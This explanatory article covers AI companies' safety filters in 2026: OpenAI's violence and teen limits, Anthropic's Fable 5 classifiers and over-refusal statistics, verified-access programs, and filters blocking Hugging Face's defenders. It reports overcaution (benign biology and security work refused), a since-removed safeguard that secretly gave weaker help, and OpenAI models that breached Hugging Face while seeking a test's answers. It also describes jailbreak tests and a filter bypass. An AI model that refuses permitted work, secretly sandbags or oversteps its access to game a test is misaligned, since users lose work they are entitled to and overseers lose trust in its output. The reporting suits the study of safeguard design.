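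Critics in the same article also objected that OpenAI had published no error rates for age prediction. A teenager mistaken for an adult gets the adult product, while an adult mistaken for a minor must confirm their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a selfie, an identity document or both, according to SMARTmania. Some adults have complained of being wrongly placed in the teen version.

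### Limits on answers about violence

OpenAI tightened its rules on violence after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The company confirmed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for extensive discussion of gun violence and had not told the police. According to Mother Jones (2026), victims allege in lawsuits that OpenAI knew of the planned attack and, after an internal debate, decided not to warn anyone. Altman publicly apologized for the failure to alert the police.

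In April, OpenAI relied on context to judge conversations about violence. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways, and says the company trains ChatGPT to recognize when a conversation moves toward a threat. On October 30, OpenAI announced further limits, some of which apply regardless of context. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) gives the fullest account of them.

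| Who is affected | What changes | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Every user | Less detail on past mass attacks and attackers, no reconstructions, no detailed comparisons of the harm done | The topic alone |
| Users whose recent chats show warning signs of violence | More conservative answers where information could be misused | Earlier messages |
| Users who seem fixated on violence | ChatGPT can end the chat, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times | The conversation |
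| Teenagers | No practical information about weapons or security systems that someone could misuse | Age alone |

The limits on past attacks apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even when the same details are available elsewhere online. Because inventing a harmless purpose doesn't help, these limits are harder to evade than a rule that depends on stated intent, which GLM-5.2 seemed to follow in CAISI's cyber tests. Users can still try to disguise the topic.

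The drawback of that robustness is that ChatGPT will now also withhold some details from historians, journalists and people who study prevention. They can still ask how an attack affected its victims and community, or how to recognize warning signs. The extra protection may be modest, since an attacker can find the withheld details with a search engine. But OpenAI also said that detailed comparisons could increase an attacker's notoriety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. Declining to rank massacres may help limit that notoriety even if the figures are public.

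OpenAI's earlier tests suggest that some tightening does little to put off ordinary users. The company introduced "safety summaries" for conversations about self-harm and harm to others, to help ChatGPT recognize danger that becomes clear only over time. OpenAI reported that in everyday chats, users in its internal tests had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. The tests don't cover people whose requests the model then refuses, but they do show that a firm can add a targeted safeguard without most customers noticing, which is much harder with a filter that reacts to a whole subject.

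CHIP, a Polish technology site, interpreted the October limits as legal self-protection. Concern about reputation and lawsuits is a plausible motive, since the limits came weeks after the Youth AI Safety Institute's report and while OpenAI faced several lawsuits. The Insider's *OpenAI запускает отдельную версию ChatGPT для подростков* reports, citing the Financial Times, that the company was also preparing for a possible share sale. Such a company can lose more from one more attacker who used ChatGPT than from refusing many users a fuller account of an old attack.

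Outsiders cannot yet judge how well the new limits work. OpenAI said it would start introducing them within weeks. It has not defined the warning signs that trigger them or published how many chats ChatGPT ends. It reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but did not give their outcomes or a figure for any earlier quarter. It plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of the year, in early 2027.

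## Claude Fable 5's strict filters and the pressure to loosen them

OpenAI's new limits on violence affect a small part of what people ask ChatGPT. Anthropic imposed much broader limits in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost every question about biology and many about computer security. Fable 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had sold to the general public, which gave customers an unusually good reason to put up with the filters and left Anthropic as well placed as any firm to keep a model strict.

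### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software, under a program called Project Glasswing. It considered the model too good at hacking for general release without stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released a public model of the same class less than three months later.

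Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on June 9. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's technical report on the two, describes them as one underlying model in two configurations. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has extra classifiers for high-risk subjects. Mythos 5 lacks some of those classifiers, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Customers who want fewer filters have to qualify for verified access, which they cannot get by paying more.

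Fable 5's new classifiers cover four subjects:

- cybersecurity;
- biology and chemistry;
- distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers;
- the development of frontier AI models.

The cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A *probe*, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of forbidden exchanges, then added to the training data imitations of the jailbreaks that most concerned it and attacks written by its own automated testers.

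Anthropic also set the filters to block some requests that it believed were harmless, which it calls the *safety margin*. This amounts to choosing a low cutoff *t*, which catches disguised harmful requests along with harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

The filter covered most of biology. Anthropic had tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models outperformed specialized protein software, and a similar skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

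Fable 5's filters were much harder to get past than those on earlier Claude models. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get each model to complete short hacking tasks. It had up to 400 turns and could restart after being blocked. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against Claude Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 with filters similar to Fable 5's and found no universal jailbreak.

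AISI, the British testing institute, had more success. Its testers got answers to single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of a longer malicious task, but not reliably the whole task. AISI cautioned that these times came from a short test in a new setting and do not show how Fable 5 compares with other systems.

### Fallback in place of refusal

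Anthropic's apps originally used Opus 4.8 as the fallback model, and the system tells users when it switches. Anthropic argued at launch that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than an outright refusal. The notice also shows users that they have reached a limit, unlike the vague partial answers that Zheng and colleagues studied.

Fallback is safe only if the weaker model can't do much harm. In a test of building working exploits for known Firefox flaws, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. An attacker caught by the filter therefore gets about as much help as a model already on sale would give, and that model also refuses some requests.

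A provider can become more permissive by upgrading the fallback model. By August, Anthropic was sending blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5, so blocked users got more capable answers even where the filter had not changed. Blocked cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8 in September.

Fallback also keeps customers with Anthropic. When Fable 5 turns someone away, another Anthropic model answers, whereas a plain refusal might have sent them to a rival. The answer is often worse, though. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports Fable 5's results on *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those that went to Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, behind 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the overall rate is a simple weighted average, the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks.

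Developers who use Fable 5 through its API get no automatic fallback unless they ask for it. By default, the system blocks the request and returns a reason, so a product built on Fable 5 can fail where Anthropic's own app would have given a weaker answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task even in ordinary use.

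### Complaints about harmless questions

Anthropic estimated at launch that the filters would trigger in less than 5% of sessions, and told Fortune (2026) that they would block some harmless requests at first. Complaints began within hours. Immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that standard cancer terminology set off the filter, according to IlSoftware.it (2026). The day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" moved a user to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Fable 5 soon answered that question normally.

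These reports and the 5% figure can both be right because the figure is an average over all sessions, though IlSoftware.it suggests that they contradict each other. If blocks were spread evenly at that rate, a person with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of meeting at least one. In practice the blocks were concentrated in certain kinds of work, so a biologist could hit one in almost every session while someone writing marketing copy might never see one.

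In independent tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second. When the testers counted refusals as wrong answers, its score fell to 55.56% and its rank to 94th, which means that the filters blocked nearly four in ten questions.

The blocks came mainly from separate classifiers rather than from the model's own training. Anthropic reported that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on the ordinary subjects covered by its usage policy. Because the classifiers were separate, the problem was easier to fix, since Anthropic could retrain a small filter without retraining Fable 5.

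### The hidden limits on AI development

According to the original system card, one of the new safeguards would make Fable 5 give deliberately less effective help, without telling the user, when it detected work on frontier language models. Anthropic has since removed this passage, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes it. The methods included altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity and making small adjustments to its parameters. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

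Anthropic said the limits were meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally strong safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, so the limits also protected its business. Outsiders could not tell whether safety or business mattered more.

The reaction was fierce, even though few users would have been affected. The researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can trust a model that becomes less capable without notice. Others objected that academics could no longer measure Fable 5's real ability. A hidden fallback gives every customer a reason to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate, while a visible one inconveniences only the users who trigger it.

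On the evening of June 10, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Requests to build large-scale training systems or design AI chips would now go openly to Opus 4.8. It said users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It did not say why, but one plausible reason is that people who can see a block can reword their request until it gets through, so the filter has to be broader.

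Within two days, customers had forced Anthropic to be open with users about the limit, but the company did not loosen it. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the category entirely.

### The export-control order

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* refers to a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

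The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past part of the cybersecurity filter. Fable 5 had identified some software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

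This evidence covers the specific task as well as the models' general ability, but it comes from the firm whose product was at stake. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic, which objected that applying the same standard to every developer would halt new releases. Still, the government had some reason for caution, because there was no agreed way to grade a jailbreak and a partial weakness in a new filter could have been the beginning of a larger one.

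The government restored access in stages, approving Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifting the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic had trained with the government's help. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. CAISI, the US testing body, examined the old and new filters and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

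The order, which followed a bypass that Anthropic believed was minor, took the model away from every customer for almost three weeks. A false positive gives one customer a weaker answer, so a firm that expects the government to react this way to a bypass has a commercial reason to block too much, whatever its customers prefer.

Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale measures how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can use it and how easy it is to find (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic asked for these rules to become regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, which would also protect it from laxer rivals.

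### The broad filters return

Customers made the same complaints when the model returned. Users posted screenshots of Fable 5 flagging questions about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly and what mitochondria do, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Unutmaz, who had complained in June, tried a question about the unsolved problems of cancer research and said he would waste no more time on the model. Users saw a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and could flag safe, routine work.

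Some users claimed that Anthropic had weakened the model after the order. The new classifier did block more coding requests, but Anthropic did not announce stricter biology filters, which had been extremely broad from the first day. The complaints in early July were therefore partly about the effects of the government's intervention and partly about a problem that existed before it.

### How Anthropic rewrote the biology filter

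On August 7 Anthropic announced that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work on the classifier's *constitution*, the written rules that tell it which content to block. Anthropic proceeded as follows:

1. It rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, so that the classifier could tell them apart from risky ones.
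2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
3. It created new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on it.
4. It checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms and teach them biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

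The update therefore looks mostly like a correction of errors. Anthropic had blocked requests to explain a blood test, which it never argued were dangerous, because its first classifier could not reliably separate them from risky ones, and waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It kept blocking the subjects it did consider dangerous.

Anthropic's figure shows how imprecise the launch filter was. Of every 1,000 biology requests that filter diverted, about 150 would still fall back after the update. If the update let no dangerous request through, at least 850 of the 1,000 blocks had been unnecessary by Anthropic's own standard.

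Anthropic did not publish the share of harmful requests that the classifier caught before and after the change. It attributes the 85% drop to the classifier getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it also shows that the boundary of what the classifier blocks moved. The drop alone therefore doesn't show whether a disguised request is now more likely to pass.

### Where the cybersecurity line moved

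The changes in cybersecurity went further. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's filter was meant to block, sorted into four categories. Its September announcement of Fable 5.1, *Made with Fable 5.1*, allows a comparison with that list.

| Category | Examples | Aim for Fable 5 in July | Fable 5.1 in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything | No announced change |
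| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic could limit access to trusted users | Finding flaws in source code allowed; testing and exploits still go to Opus |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin | Finding flaws in source code allowed |
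| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analyzing logs | Allow; any block is a mistake | Fewer mistaken blocks |

Fable 5.1 can look for flaws in source code for any customer. Anthropic already considered some of that work acceptable in July, but its filters blocked it as part of a safety margin, so allowing it corrected an error. But in July Anthropic also meant to block searches for flaws that only top experts could find. Neither its September announcement nor the summary of its new system card repeats that restriction, so Anthropic seems to have loosened its policy as well.

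Anthropic defends the change by arguing that finding a flaw helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can fix it. The company still blocks Fable 5.1 from writing exploits, the step that turns a flaw into an attack. But an attacker could find a flaw with Fable 5.1 and build the exploit with another model. Fable 5.1 is also better at hacking than Fable 5, so Anthropic loosened its filters on a more dangerous model.

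The new filter remained strict in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the company kept a wider safety margin because the model was more capable. The filter produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but it was more likely to trigger than the filter on Opus 5, which already allowed searches for flaws in source code. Requests about life sciences research still went to the Opus models.

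Anthropic's headline number for cybersecurity combines better accuracy with a looser rule. The announcement says in one place that the new safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and in another that users of its coding tool should see about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because Fable 5.1 may now search for flaws. Interventions that enforced the old rule were not false positives, so how much of the improvement came from better accuracy is unknown. The comparison is with Fable 5's previous safeguards. If those still included the stricter classifier from the end of June, some of the drop simply reversed a tightening that the government had prompted.

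Anthropic's limits could also loosen without any decision by the company to relax them. Its July rules defined a risky search for flaws by comparison with what other widely available models could find. The proposed severity scale works the same way, so a jailbreak that reveals something every scanner already detects counts as harmless. This is sensible, but it means that more requests become permitted whenever a rival releases a stronger model or an open model catches up, even if nobody competes on permissiveness.

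### What customers obtained

Customers objected to Anthropic's rule that all traffic on its Mythos-class models be stored for 30 days, including traffic that came through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic wanted the records to detect jailbreaks spread over many requests and to find false positives. Businesses that handle confidential material often insist that a provider keep nothing, and Anthropic admitted in June that the rule carried "real costs" with customers.

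By September it had a replacement, which it developed with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Customers would keep the data in their own cloud storage, and by default their own staff would do any human review. The system was due to arrive in phases from the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

For those customers, Anthropic temporarily gave up records it had described as part of its defense against jailbreaks. Large, known businesses are unlikely to be attackers themselves, so the added risk may be small. But the records made the system more robust without changing which requests it refuses, and customers' objections were a stated reason for giving them up. This is the most direct evidence in this case that losing business can limit robustness.

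The government and customers therefore pressed hardest for different changes. The government wanted the cybersecurity filter to withstand a known bypass, and Anthropic made it stricter in June. Customers wanted fewer interruptions and less data storage, and they got both by September. The government also stayed involved in verified access. Anthropic developed its verified-access program for life scientists with US officials, and in September Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of US organizations.

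### Whether customers left

Some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions in July. An X user called HealthRanger responded to the complaints by advertising a free AI engine that would discuss cancer research, vaccines and "natural cures". For a researcher who needs the most capable model, such a service is a poor substitute. NDTV Profit's account does not mention any large developer advertising against Fable 5's filters.

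Fable 5's ability probably kept many customers from leaving. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad and listed the data rule as another drawback, but still judged Fable 5 the best model. That fits Caoui's estimate of how much users value a capable model, though it applies less to biologists, who often got Opus when they chose Fable 5.

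Anthropic seems to have taken the risk of losing customers seriously, since it presented Fable 5.1 as a response to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that this could become the standard approach to releases, in which a more intelligent model is no longer enough. However, a firm might make the same changes to win new business without having lost any.

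Anthropic's announcements include no cancellation figures, and total usage would be hard to interpret because other things changed too. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, and Anthropic had rationed it from the start. The company planned to remove it from subscription plans on June 23 and then charge for use by credits, because it was unsure of having enough computing capacity. A firm that can't serve all the demand for a product loses little when some frustrated users give up. Anthropic then released Fable 5.1, which performed better and cost about 25% less for typical work, so growth after September would not show that looser filters had attracted anyone.

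The August update allows a cleaner comparison because it relaxed the biology filter without changing the main model. It should have mattered most to people whose biology requests had been blocked. If they used Fable 5 much more in the following weeks while other customers did not, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much usage the old filter had prevented. Only Anthropic has the records to make that comparison.

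## Cyber defenders turned away by safety filters

Most customers blocked by Fable 5's filters lost some time and got a weaker answer. In July 2026, filters on commercial models blocked the model-sharing site Hugging Face while it was investigating a break-in to its own systems. It finished the investigation using an open-weight model from China.

### The lockout at Hugging Face

An autonomous AI agent got into part of Hugging Face's systems through a rigged dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion was flagged by the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts. The security team then wanted AI agents to work through the intruder's log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder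 had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

The team first sent this material to leading models through commercial APIs. The material contained real attack commands, code for exploiting software flaws and traces of the servers that directed the attack. The providers' filters blocked the requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the log, and the stolen credentials in it, on the company's systems.

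Hugging Face's disclosure did not name the models that turned it away. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable, and Fortune (2026) also points to Anthropic. If the models were Anthropic's, the block seems inconsistent with the company's own rules, since its July list included log analysis among the benign uses that Fable 5's filter should allow. But this log was full of working attack code, which a filter could easily misclassify as a request about exploits.

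On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had carried out the attack while looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual filters to measure their full capabilities. The attacking models therefore faced fewer restrictions than the defender, without anyone having to jailbreak them.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that restricting a defender's tools adds almost no safety when the threat is a state, an insider or a laboratory testing with refusals disabled. The argument is persuasive for those three threats, but filters on commercial models are mainly meant to stop less capable attackers, who have no unrestricted frontier model of their own. This incident does not show how many of those attackers the filters stop.

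Some accounts also exaggerate the harm the lockout caused. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* claims that effective defense would have been impossible without the switch. Hugging Face itself credits GLM-5.2 with the forensic analysis, which it says took hours instead of days. A delay of days is serious while an intruder may still hold working credentials, but the team had detected the attack before trying any of the blocked models.

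Other security workers had the same problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, because the filters on newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of exploit code. In April, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) described how its author, a security researcher, asked Claude about new configuration options in Git, a standard tool for managing code, and got a notice that the request seemed to violate Anthropic's usage policy.

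### What the text of a request leaves out

A responder and an attacker can send a filter exactly the same log. Let the odds of an attacker be the number of attackers who send such material divided by the number of responders who do. After reading the text, a filter should judge the odds as

odds(attacker | text) = odds(attacker) × P(text | attacker) / P(text | responder).

If both kinds of sender are equally likely to submit this text, the last fraction is 1 and the text gives the filter no evidence about which kind sent it. A better classifier doesn't help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two.

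A responder can explain that they are investigating a breach, but an attacker can make the same claim, so a filter that accepts it is very easy to jailbreak. To make the filter robust, the provider has to train it to ignore such claims, which makes it block honest responders more reliably. The responder might split the log into pieces or reword the request, but attackers use those methods too, and a robust filter catches them.

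A summary of an intrusion is less dangerous than a new exploit, so a filter that gave more weight to the requested answer than to the input could let more forensic work through. Such a filter still could not settle every case, because a responder needs a list of exposed credentials to cancel them, and an intruder could use the same list to go further into the network.

Information about the sender can help distinguish defenders from attackers when the text of their requests cannot. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people submit attack logs, and 50 of them are attackers. Blocking everyone stops the 50 attackers but also 950 responders. If an identity check approves 90% of responders and 2% of attackers, the provider serves 855 responders and one attacker, while 95 responders remain locked out. The provider becomes much more permissive toward defenders with a small loss of safety. This result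 depends on the 2% rate, which determined attackers will try to raise by inventing a company or stealing an approved account.

### How advocates of open models used the event

After the lockout, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a company under attack can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get its account flagged. Open models, he said, "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models. In its more cautious disclosure, the company advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

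David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, went further and saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". This reasoning would drive a race to the bottom, since it makes a rival's threshold the standard for everyone. Taken literally, it would also cover building exploits, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit tasks in CAISI's tests that stated no malicious purpose.

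Sacks's complaint that filters were too strict also conflicted with what the government had demanded within the previous two months. In June the administration had blocked Fable 5 over a weakness in its cyber filter, and it had initially asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its filters, as Forlini reports.

Two industry initiatives followed, and accounts often conflate them. One is an open letter, published on July 24 as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the leading American ones. The letter does not mention Hugging Face. Its signatories urge Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models, arguing in part that defenders need models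 comparable to those attackers use. They concede that nobody can control the weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. More than 270 organizations had signed by August 3, including Venice, the seller of uncensored chat.

On July 27 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that promised to build and share open security tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* based its case for open models on the lockout. Nvidia wrote that the world needs both closed and open models, and asked regulators to treat open ones as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The alliance's members include Hugging Face, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

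OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though both sell mostly closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, while the large laboratories charge for access to models that only they hold. By that reasoning, OpenAI's signature is surprising. But signing did not commit OpenAI to anything about what its own models refuse, so it is weak evidence that the company was becoming more permissive.

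Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and regarded those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

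Amodei disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. His example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case.

The example is strong for biology but has little bearing on the kind of work Hugging Face was doing. A software defender can often fix a flaw within days, and reading the log of a finished attack mainly helps the victim. Anthropic itself made a similar argument in September, when it let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, reasoning that finding them helps defenders more than attackers. The letter makes the opposite error by extending an argument about cybersecurity to open models in general. Whether access favors defenders depends on how quickly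 they can act on a model's output, which differs by subject and organization. A water utility with old equipment and two technicians may take months to install a fix that a software company deploys overnight.

### Checking who is asking

Open-weight models are available to attackers as well as defenders. Before the breach, OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun offering verified access, which is meant to limit such tools to defenders.

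OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April, it added tiers and a more permissive model for the highest tiers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses at different levels of access to a request for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. At the default level, the system flagged the chat or offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. The same GPT-5.5 model wrote the exploit for a verified defender, but declined when the user then asked to try it on a live target. The specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for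 attacking the live target and checked that it worked by breaking into a vulnerable test service. OpenAI says its safeguards for verified users still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

In August, OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its program for cyber defenders, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each completed a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login:

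| Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialized model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test, so most refusals must have come from the model's training. Blue could still be useful to defenders, because the test covers offensive techniques, whereas Hugging Face needed a model to read a log and was blocked by a filter. OpenAI lists incident response and malware analysis among Blue's uses and admits that its default safeguards can block legitimate defense. The percentages count every answer, including any with an exploit that fails.

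One of Anthropic's two programs, Project Glasswing, began with Claude Mythos Preview and gives Anthropic's strongest cyber models to organizations it selects. In June, Anthropic added 150 organizations in industries such as power and healthcare across 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic declined to name the new organizations.

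The free Cyber Verification Program takes applications from security professionals. Approved customers can do dual-use work, such as exploiting a flaw to prove that it exists, but prohibited uses stay blocked for everyone. Cycode, a software security company that joined, said it had gained access to Claude's full dual-use capabilities. The program began with a single level. With Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic divided it into three tiers, so customers can apply for access to a Mythos model, which Anthropic also gives to customers it picks.

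| Program | Who qualifies | What the provider loosens | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Approved people and organizations doing authorized defense | Filters on cyber requests | Thousands of defenders in 2,000 organizations and workspaces, Blue and Red together |
| Daybreak Red | Approved teams that test exploits or attack systems with the owner's permission | Filters and most trained refusals | Included above |
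| Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals who apply, with three tiers | Blocks on dual-use work | Unknown |
| Project Glasswing | Organizations Anthropic selects | Access to Mythos models | About 200 in June 2026 |

The Daybreak figure comes from OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026). OpenAI counts its customers differently from Anthropic, and Glasswing is only the more exclusive of Anthropic's programs, so the table does not show which company has approved more defenders.

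### Who remains outside

An organization that waits until an attack begins to apply for access may get it too late. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. Three hours is quick for an application, but Hugging Face finished its whole analysis in hours. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program only after the breach.

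Approval may also favor people who are already established. Based on early cases, AppSec Santa suspects that Anthropic looks for public work tied to an organization, such as published research or a security firm with customers. Students and newcomers have less of this to show. Anthropic also restricts independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters to the Defense Access tier, while organizations using its API or enterprise plan can apply for any of the three tiers.

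Confidentiality needs also keep some well-known organizations from getting verified access. In July, Anthropic required members of its Cyber Verification Program to let it retain their data, and the program covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable. To use Opus with verified access, Hugging Face would have had to let Anthropic retain a log full of live credentials. Hugging Face avoided this by running GLM-5.2 itself, but many smaller victims of attacks lack the hardware and staff to do the same.

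OpenAI is trying to reach some of these smaller organizations. In September it committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. It is prioritizing water systems, electric grids, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. It also lets security vendors build its cyber models into their products. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported 16 such partners in August, and OpenAI announced more than 35 products and services in September. A small bank may therefore benefit from these models without applying to OpenAI, but OpenAI has to rely more on its partners to notice misuse.

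Verification does little for people like Helton, whose question about Git hardly looks like security work. A developer who is wrongly blocked once is unlikely to submit identity documents to avoid another block, so only a more accurate filter helps in such cases.

### Two thresholds at one firm

Verified access lets a firm be permissive to some customers and strict to the rest. The gap between 1.5% and 95.0% on OpenAI's test is far wider than the differences between rival firms' models in the tests by Li and colleagues, though the requests were not the same. Verified access also lets a firm respond to complaints from professional customers without loosening its filters for everyone. OpenAI says it made GPT-5.6-Cyber in response to security researchers who kept running into refusals from the earlier cyber model. Customer pressure lowered refusals in that case, but only for people OpenAI had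 approved.

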